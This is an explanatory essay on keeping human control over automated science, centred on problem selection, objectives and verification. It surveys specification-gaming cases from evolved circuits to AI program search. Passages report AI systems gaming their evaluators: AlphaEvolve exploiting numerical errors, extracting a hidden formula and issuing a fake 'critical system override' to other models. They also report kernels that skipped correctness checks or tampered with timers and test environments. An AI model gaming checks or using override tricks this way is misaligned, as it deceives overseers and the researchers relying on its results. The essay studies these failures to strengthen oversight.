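# Which Steps of Research People Must Keep to Control Automated Science

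## The research loop and its three control points

Automated science is research in which machines do work that scientists used to do, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results. It predates the language models that now dominate it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Robot Scientist" that was forming and testing hypotheses about yeast genes two decades ago, and its successor Adam, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Newer systems connect a large language model (a program trained on text, like those behind chatbots) to computer code, laboratory robots or both. Some handle everything from picking a topic to writing the paper. When people hand over work, they also hand over decisions, and how far they can still steer the research, or stop it, depends on which decisions they hand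 over.

Research is a loop, whether or not it is automated. Someone chooses a question, defines success, runs experiments, checks the results and uses them to shape the next question. A control point is a step in this loop at which a person can change or stop what the research does. Three steps matter most. Problem selection is the choice of which questions to work on. Objective specification is the definition of success, as a goal in words, a measure or a scoring program. Result verification is the checking of whether a claim is true, independently of the process that produced it. A step is delegated when a machine makes the decision there, even if a person formally approves it.

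### One turn of the loop: a better battery

Every battery has an electrolyte, the material that ions cross between the electrodes. In most lithium batteries it is a liquid. Engineers would like a solid instead, but few solids let lithium through quickly and also withstand the battery's voltage. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a solid electrolyte by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

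People did the first step, problem selection. They chose to study solid electrolytes and picked 54 elements that seemed plausible in a lithium battery. Swapping those elements into known crystal structures gave them 32,598,079 candidates.

The team then had to define the objective, turning "a good electrolyte" into a series of numerical filters that a computer could apply. A candidate had to be stable, block electrons, withstand the voltages at both electrodes, and let lithium move through it fast enough in simulation. Later filters removed materials that contained expensive elements such as scandium and caesium, or that were too stiff or too dense. Machine-learning models and physics simulations ran the screen on about a thousand virtual machines in under 80 hours. The stability filter left 589,609 candidates, the electrical and diffusion filters left 147, and the practical ones left 23.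 That scale is no longer unusual. *MatOS* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for materials research, reports a similar screen that cut 30,364,908 structures to 97.

To verify the predictions, chemists tried to make four of the materials in a laboratory. Three attempts gave the same compound in a crystal form that chemists already knew well. The fourth material, Na₂LiYCl₆, seems to have formed. Simulation had predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre near room temperature, but the chemists measured about 0.0022 at 100 °C, where ions move more easily. The prediction was therefore more than fifty times too high. The material still conducted about 37 times better than its lithium-free parent compound, and the team considers the family worth developing.

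The team acknowledges that this search's filters would have rejected most known electrolytes, including prominent sulfides and oxides. Recognizing such mistakes takes someone who knows the field, because laboratory tests cover only the materials that passed. The team expects looser filters to yield more candidates, so another round of the loop would start by loosening them.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

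*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) divides problem selection into three levels: setting the research area, formulating the specific question and choosing which outputs to report. Reporting comes at the end of the loop, but it is part of problem selection because it determines which answers the outside world sees. Different parties can control different levels. In published demonstrations of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, the software generated the ideas. Fujimura points out that people named the subfield and, for the second version, also picked the most promising output to submit.

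According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a good research question is open, answerable, specific, connected to existing knowledge and important enough to justify its cost. Software can estimate much of this, but the paper holds that it cannot determine on its own which human needs should come first. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of solid electrolytes. A program can look for materials that conduct well, or for ones that are easy to manufacture or recycle, but the preference among those aims is a human choice "the system simply inherits". They add that tools influence the choice even when people make it, because researchers drift toward problems with plenty of data and results that are easy to score. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which AI adoption was associated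 with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied.

Objective specification is the step that turns a research question into a test. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) ran a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. People chose the family of materials, lithium chlorides with the spinel crystal structure, and defined success as conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre in a sample that was more than 80% spinel. Language-model agents then designed 263 of the 352 samples. One mixture reached about 0.14 millisiemens per centimetre, among the best readings of the campaign. However, X-ray measurements kept showing 15 to 30% of another phase, a known fast conductor that probably caused the high reading. An agent flagged the anomaly because its instructions asked for spinel as well as conductivity. Follow-up experiments never removed the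 impurity while keeping the conductivity high. If conductivity had been the only objective, the agents could have drifted toward samples with more impurity and recorded them as progress.

An objective guides the search while it runs. Verification tests the resulting claim, and is most useful when it relies on something the search could not optimize. Many automated loops use one program, the evaluator, for both. It scores each candidate, the scores determine which candidates survive, and the winning score becomes the finding. Engineers who evolved electronic circuits worked roughly this way. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do too; *EurekAgent* (2026) describes them as using language models to propose programs and an evaluator to guide selection.

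Ding and colleagues looked at nine research systems that feed their results back into the next step. In seven, the feedback came from inside the loop, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's grade. For another, the public material did not show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to select the next experiment. The count is rough, because a second reader working from abstracts agreed with only half of the autonomy labels in a sample, but seven to one is still a wide margin.

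Sharing one program does little harm when the score measures everything being claimed. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a claim that the proof is valid needs no further test, though whether anyone understands the proof is a separate matter. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted work in information theory, notes that someone must still verify the translation from the intended result into the formal one. A simulated diffusion rate is a much weaker test, because the goal is a battery that works outside the simulation.

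### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The simulated diffusion rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Part of the reason is selection. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, so selecting the top 23 out of 32 million favours lucky errors as well as high quality, and the winners will on average be worse than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the regressional form of the law. In the extremal form, strong optimization reaches candidates so unusual that the proxy no longer tracks the goal, often with little warning. The paper also lists causal and adversarial forms. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024)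 studies how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimization pushes the measure up. It distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that huge errors are rare but do occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that goal and error are independent, and finds that when both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect.

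*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested an optimizer with fixed objectives in a search for antibiotics. The optimizer increased the predicted antibacterial activity of its candidates, but they scored significantly lower on resemblance to usable drugs than candidates from a version that could revise its objectives.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

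Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call optimizing a given function the "easy problem" of science. A scientist specifies the input, the output and a way to compare the output with the truth, and an algorithm optimizes the function. The engineering can still be very difficult. The "hard problem" is finding the function and the question. It involves deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect, and revising both when the work shows that the problem was wrongly chosen.

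Their best modern example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The original problem was to explain the physical process by which a chain of amino acids folds. Before any training began, AlphaFold2's human designers chose to set that process aside and predict only the final shape. This let them use a large amount of sequence data that was useless for the original problem, and the average error fell from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which is precise enough for biologists to work with. But the program does not model folding, and it cannot be relied on to predict the effect of a new mutation.

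In the battery search, too, people selected the problem and specified the objective before giving the machine the easy problem. Battleday and Gershman wrote that humans were, for now, the only intelligent system capable of solving the hard one. Machines have since taken on part of it. Du and colleagues built SAGA, in which language-model agents analyse the results of a search, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring programs. Scientists can take part in both the analysis and the planning, comment on the analysis alone, or stay out. In the antibiotic work, the fully automatic version found that its top molecules contained many fragments prone to metabolic breakdown, so it added a score for metabolic stability. The team then synthesized 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four strongly inhibited *E. coli* in combination with a compound that disrupts the bacterium's outer membrane, and one of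 the four also showed minimal toxicity to human cells. People had set the broad goals, and the laboratory test was independent of the scores the agents had written. Fujimura's agents go further and choose the research question.

### Formal control and meaningful oversight

A chemist who signs the list of 23 survivors before it goes to the laboratory has formal control, but signing without any independent assessment is rubber-stamping. Meaningful oversight requires that the chemist can notice a problem, understand it well enough to judge it, and change the outcome in time.

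Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective human oversight. Overseers need causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including staying attentive through a dull job) and the intention to reduce the risk. A "pseudo-option" is a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

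People can easily sign off on work without these conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve repeated requests from an AI agent stop looking closely at what they approve. The agents also produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, warns that overload, or merely fluent output, turns substantive review into a formality. Fewer manual approvals need not mean less oversight, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

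Four questions help to tell whether people hold a step in substance or only on paper.

1. Can a person notice an error at this step? A failed synthesis is hard to miss. A good material that a filter discarded among 32 million others is very easy to miss.

2. Can they correct it? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's capacity to act, including authority and skill, from the existence of a workable intervention at that moment. The battery screen took less than 80 hours of computing, so a team could change a filter and run it again. The Berkeley campaign took 53 days, and a mistake in its aim that came to light on the last day could only have helped the next campaign.

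3. What does checking cost as output grows? A proof checker answers within seconds, Bisht and colleagues observe, while a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and a synthesis can take months. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues that verification now limits AI-assisted science, because researchers can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes the same bind in policing, where proper review of a general-purpose system repeats the analysis that the system was there to save.

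4. Would another step catch the error? *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) recommends human checkpoints at the boundaries between phases, where errors are most likely to spread. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, calls for verification at every stage, partly because language models tend to read a signal into errors. In the battery search, the laboratory caught the false conductivity prediction. It could not have caught a poor choice of battery problem.

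### Who held each step

The person or machine that made the decision varies from case to case, and sometimes within a single step.

| Case | Problem selection | Objective specification | Result verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery screen (Chen and colleagues) | People | People, through filters | Chemists in a laboratory |
| Evolved circuits and program search | People | People, who write the evaluator | The evaluator during the search; people afterwards, if they look further |
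| Robotic laboratory (Fei and colleagues) | People chose the material family; agents chose most samples | People | X-ray and conductivity measurements, partly by hand |
| The AI Scientist | People set the area and chose outputs to show; the system chose the question | People set the overall measure in the first version | An automated reviewer; workshop reviewers for the second version |
| Computer-checked mathematics | Mostly people | People state the result; AI sometimes translates it | A proof checker; people for the translation |
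| Agents that revise objectives (Du and colleagues) | People set the broad goals | Agents, in the fully automatic mode | Laboratory tests |
| Agents that choose questions (Fujimura) | People set the area in a sentence or two; the agent chose the question | The agent | An AI reviewer from another model family, which reran each study |

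## Evolutionary design, from evolved circuits to program search

In evolutionary design, people choose the problem and write the objective, and a computer searches for the designs that score best. People don't tell the computer how to solve the problem, and a design can survive to the next round without anyone understanding it. Engineers worked this way long before language models existed, so there is a good record of what goes wrong when people choose the problem and objective but hand over the search.

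### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm imitates breeding. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to horse breeders mating their fastest animals. The engineer needs a fitness function, which is a program or instrument that scores each design, and a way to write each design as data, such as a string of bits. The computer then repeats a cycle of scoring and breeding the designs.

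1. It creates a population of designs, often at random. Nearly all of them are useless.
2. It scores each design with the fitness function. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before the robot falls over.
3. It selects parents, favouring the designs with high scores.
4. It makes children by copying parents with small random changes (mutation) or by splicing two parents together (crossover). The children form the next population, and the computer goes back to scoring.

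Small advantages add up over thousands of generations. The fitness function is the evaluator in this loop, so anything its author wanted but left out of the score does not affect which designs survive.

### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. He used a 10 by 10 grid of cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring can be changed by software. Each cell could perform a simple logic function and pass signals to its neighbours, and 1,800 bits described the whole arrangement.

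The task would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Every candidate ran on the real chip. A generator played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and an instrument called an integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each tone. The score was:

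fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the five readings at 10 kHz) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed a lot between the two tones. Because the formula takes the absolute value, either tone could produce the high voltage, and the best circuits switched from one to the other partway through the run.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%. Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, slight frequency effects in the measurement gave these useless circuits a small positive score, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson had therefore revised the objective more than once before the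 successful run began.

The population held 50 circuits. The best one passed unchanged into each new generation, and the other 49 were children with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on another project in the meantime. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

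Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. About half the cells had no path to the output, so in theory they could not affect it. He ran a program that froze cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one frozen if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary, but some of these had no path to the output. Freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The automatic test missed several cells whose individual effects were tiny, and he had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch them.

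The circuit also depended on the chip's temperature and on its position on the chip. During evolution the temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output became unsteady. When he loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

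Lehman and colleagues' retelling goes slightly further than the 1996 experiments. They say the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the manufacturing quirks of one particular chip. Thompson worried that the circuit would fail on a second chip, but his paper reports no such test.

The circuit fully met its objective, so this was not cheating in any useful sense. But an engineer would also want it to work on any chip of that model and in an ordinary room, and the objective included neither requirement. Thompson proposed adding both requirements by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

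### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, on a board of ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The target was 25 kilohertz without any capacitors, which normally set the timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, reports that rewarding only true oscillation failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. He added a reward for a steady frequency close to the target, but only above 60 hertz, so that hum from the 50-hertz mains supply would not count.

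Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency jumped about. They had apparently become radio receivers that used the board's printed tracks as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Layzell had guarded against a different source of interference, but not this one. The radio waves stayed stable enough over the two-millisecond sample to earn the circuits a good score.

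Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation of the circuit did not oscillate at all. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed without it, so the instrument used to check them was also part of what made them work. Bird and Layzell could confirm by measurement that the oscillators hit their target, but could not fully explain how.

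### An antenna that flew

Evolved hardware can be dependable. Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an antenna for the three small satellites that the agency's Space Technology 5 mission put into orbit in 2006. The mission's engineers supplied the requirements, such as the radio frequencies and the directions the signal had to cover. The algorithm generated bent-wire shapes and scored them in an electromagnetic simulation. The team then built and measured prototypes.

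Partway through the project, the planned orbit changed and the first design no longer met the requirements. The team changed its software, mostly the fitness function, and had new prototypes within a month. The antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It looks something like an unfolded paper clip, as strange as Thompson's circuit, but people had written down what the mission needed and tested the finished antenna against it, so they did not have to trust the simulator's score.

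### High scores that nobody wanted

Specification gaming, which machine-learning researchers often call reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for stories of surprises, received 90 submissions and published 32. They think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select for and what they selected for.

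In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, with the aim of getting them to walk or crawl. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and just fell over, sometimes with a somersault. Anyone watching the simulation could see the problem, and the fix was to let each creature settle before scoring began.

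Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and ran into the same trouble twice. His first score, the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, favoured tall towers that never moved. He switched to measuring how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some scores then rose nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched those creatures, he saw top-heavy poles that fell over and flung their feet into the air.

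GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, failed in a different way. In one set of experiments, the objective was to minimize the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores at once, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct outputs, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

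In a 1997 project, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the braking when a cable catches an aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a smooth, quick stop, and the score favoured low forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then checked the physics simulator. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator recorded as a very gentle landing.

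In another experiment, evolved programs passed a test designed to remove them. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

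Ofria randomized the inputs, but that helped only a little. The organisms now performed only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and, during the run, removing any line that sped up. His original test had stopped being an independent check once it decided which organisms survived, because evolution then selected for whatever passed it.

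In other cases the experimenters left out a requirement that any expert would have taken for granted, because people do not think to prohibit solutions that would never occur to them. An evolved lens system beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another search inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its excellent scores delighted the experimenters until an expert looked at the layouts and saw chaotic piles that no geologist would accept.

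A suspicious result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for routing an input signal and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case. It passed them all because it made clever use of the order in which the system evaluated its rules. The team needed the exhaustive test because they could not tell from the score alone whether the solution worked or exploited a bug.

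### Language models as the source of variation

Random mutation is an inefficient way to change a computer program because most random edits break it. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, replaced mutation with a language model. A user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator. The model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes new versions. The evaluator runs and scores them, and FunSearch adds the best to the pool it uses for later prompts. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics.

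FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, uses the same cycle on a larger scale. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) list the differences in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and needs millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. It can also optimize several measures at once and spend hours on each evaluation.

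Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly asked for programs that search for a mathematical object rather than build one directly. Each program had a fixed time to search, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. The system matched the best known result on most problems and improved on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593.

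Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, and the user typically wrote the evaluator. Experts in the problem always got much better results than other users, mainly because they gave better advice in the prompt.

Ding and colleagues tie the success of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to these executable evaluators. They say a discovery is trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, decides what counts. But a fully automatic verifier can still measure the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluators.

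This happened with the team's first problem, which was to find a function that made a certain integral as large as possible. The evaluator estimated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding wildly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate to get impossibly high scores. The team would now restrict the candidates to step functions with steps of a fixed size, which leaves much less room for such errors.

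A later problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for any given density of connections. Mathematicians already know the answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upward. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 points on or above the curve, joined them with straight lines and rewarded it for making the area under those lines small. A straight line between two points on an arc passes below the arc, so AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the arcs as possible, and its area came out smaller than the area under the true curve. The team saw at once that this was impossible and replaced the straight lines with boundaries that are guaranteed by theory to be valid. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

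In both cases the score was better than is mathematically possible, so the error was easy to spot. If nobody had known the true curve, the false result might have looked like a new record.

Evaluators that contain a language model are even easier to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that guessed a hidden function by sending questions to a cheap language model that had access to it. The model's instructions were to answer simple questions and never reveal the function, but certain phrasings made it output the formula, and the highest-scoring programs came to be those that extracted the formula fastest.

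Another experiment used a logic puzzle in which cheap models played three guards, some of whom lie. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models could not reliably follow the convoluted questions. Later programs reached the full $110 by using a fake "critical system override" announcement to instruct the guard to answer truthfully. The team could follow this change of approach in AlphaEvolve's code comments.

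An evaluator can also be too narrow even when nobody exploits it. In one olympiad problem, the goal was to find the fewest tiles that cover a square grid in a particular way. The team prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every grid size, but scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for those sizes but performed inconsistently on others. Similarly, Thompson's circuit worked reliably only near the temperatures at which it was evaluated.

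The team therefore did a good deal of checking beyond the automated score. For the spheres, the evaluator allowed tiny numerical overlaps, and a separate mathematical argument turned the approximate arrangement into an exact one. For one construction in three dimensions, other AI systems wrote a proof and translated it into a form that a proof checker accepted. The proofs for the four-dimensional version were too hard for this approach, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

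### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, the company that built The AI Scientist, used the same method to make programs run faster. A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics chip, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. The AI CUDA Engineer, released in February 2025, used language models to translate standard machine-learning code into kernels and then evolved them. Each kernel was supposed to give the same output as the original code in less time. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, quoted Sakana's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x".

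Outsiders tried to reproduce the speedups and failed. A user on Twitter examined some of the kernels and found that part of the gain came from an error in the evaluator. The company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, according to the updated news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

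*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, documents a similar memory bug in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The checker ran the original code before the new kernel, which could receive the same block of memory with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

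In September 2025 Sakana published its own post-mortem and a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A revised version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when tasks with known loopholes were excluded. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by skipping operations that happened to be redundant in the test or by hard-coding answers for specific inputs. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass and still be useless in practice.

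The stricter benchmark varies the inputs and measures running time in several ways. Lange and colleagues also added language models that read each kernel and predict whether it is correct. These predictions were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so kernels that pass this filter are still tested on real hardware.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the episode as a gap in the specification. People who read about a faster kernel assume that it works for every input shape it is supposed to handle, but the test covered only shapes that the search had already seen. The paper proposes writing such requirements formally, but concedes that this will not eliminate the problem.

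By 2026, benchmark designers expected attacks on their evaluators. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks, such as writing a kernel and then never calling it, and includes a guide for judging whether a claimed speedup is physically plausible. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports subtler tricks. Some AI agents moved work to background threads or other channels that the timer did not cover, so the kernel appeared to finish early. Others stored results between runs or tampered with the test environment. The benchmark's defences include checking that important functions are still at the same memory address after a kernel has run.

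*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents game their tests, found much higher rates on problems with ambiguous statements. In some of these problems, the test accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so an honest program was unlikely to pass.

### Which step failed, and which one caught it

Specifying the objective is arguably the most dangerous step for people to lose, because search amplifies errors in it. Suppose one design in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. An engineer who sketches 50 designs has about a 0.05% chance of hitting on one. Thompson's run scored roughly 250,000 circuits, and a random sample of that size would include at least one such design about 92% of the time. Evolution does not sample at random, so the real figure could be higher or lower, but once an exploit scores well, the algorithm breeds from it and can spread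 it through the whole population.

The same flaw also disables the check inside the loop, because the evaluator that guides the search also judges the results. Better search makes this problem worse. Krcah and Ofria both found that patching one loophole often exposes another.

A weakness of this argument is that people had kept objective specification in all of these cases. Sims, Feldt, Layzell and Sakana's engineers wrote or chose the objectives themselves, and the errors were theirs. The cases are strong evidence that objectives are hard to write, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a machine writes them. They also show that keeping this step gives little protection by itself.

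People saved these projects by verifying the results and looking at more than the score. Krcah watched the creatures move, Layzell connected an oscilloscope, and a stranger on the internet read Sakana's code. Nobody knew that the objective needed fixing until these checks were done. If the checking had been left to the same evaluator, the falling towers would have been recorded as excellent jumpers. People also needed the authority to rewrite the objective, but they had to inspect the results first to know that it was wrong.

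The errors were also easy to correct. A simulation can run again overnight, and even Thompson's experiment needed only a few weeks. The false speedups reached the public before anyone outside the company had checked them, but anyone could test the kernels. An error in the objective would be much more serious in research where the results are hard to inspect or nobody can repeat the work.

The published record probably makes inspection look more reliable than it is, because it consists of errors that somebody noticed. Lehman and colleagues asked for memorable surprises and picked the best, so their collection cannot show how often such errors occur. Most of the cases also had an obvious warning sign, such as a creature falling on its face, an unexpected perfect score or a result that beat a mathematical limit. A loophole that improved a score by 10% would have looked like ordinary progress.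 There is also some bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so many errors that people caught and fixed are never published.

An audit gives a better idea of how common flaws are. Lange and colleagues cite a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which judged about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks to be problematic. People had written and published these tasks as sound tests. METR's count also includes flaws such as inefficient baseline code, so it is only a rough guide to how many tasks an agent could game. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists 15 strategies, drawn from public reports, for exploiting KernelBench.

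## Automated laboratories and the dispute over A-Lab

An automated laboratory tests hypotheses on real yeast, powders or proteins, and yeast grows or fails to grow regardless of what the software predicted. Experiments should therefore be harder to game than the scoring programs used in evolutionary search. But an instrument produces only a growth curve or a series of peaks, which a person or a program still has to interpret. Laboratories differ widely in how much of this interpretation they leave to software.

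### Adam and Eve

Ross King and his colleagues in Britain built the first Robot Scientist to work out what genes do. They started from a logical model, written by people, of how yeast makes certain amino acids (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*). The robot worked with yeast strains that each lacked one gene. A strain missing the gene for a necessary enzyme grows only if its food supplies the chemical it can no longer make, so its growth on different diets gives clues to what the missing gene does.

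The software listed the hypotheses that fitted the results so far and chose the experiment expected to rule out the wrong ones at the lowest cost. It then ran the experiment and dropped any hypotheses the result contradicted. It did about as well as people, and cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random. Biologists already knew the right answers, so the team could check the robot's conclusions.

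Its successor, Adam, worked on questions that seemed open. Biochemists knew that yeast carries out certain reactions but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam's software looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched for similar genes in yeast and proposed those as candidates. Adam then grew strains that lacked each candidate and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes this way.

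Adam's hypotheses all had the same form, "this gene encodes this enzyme", because people had built the model and chosen the databases behind them. A biologist could read any of them and know what evidence would count against it. Adam's log was just as formal, dividing the research into more than 10,000 units, nested ten levels deep, and linking 6.6 million growth measurements to their logical descriptions.

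Growth is indirect evidence, since losing a gene can slow a cell for many reasons. The researchers therefore took three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, purified the proteins they encode and confirmed by hand that the proteins catalysed the reaction. They also searched the literature and found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions because its database was incomplete. Its conclusions were right, but its yeast-growth experiments could not have shown that others had already reached them.

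Eve, a later robot, looks for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs against neglected tropical diseases* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how people chose the diseases and engineered the tests that define a promising compound. Eve screens part of a chemical library, learns which structures tend to work and uses that to choose what to test next. The team validated one of Eve's findings, that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 strongly inhibits an enzyme from a malaria parasite.

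### How A-Lab worked

A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led the team that built it with Google DeepMind. The team wanted to speed up synthesis because computers can predict stable materials much faster than chemists can make them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab's first series of experiments.

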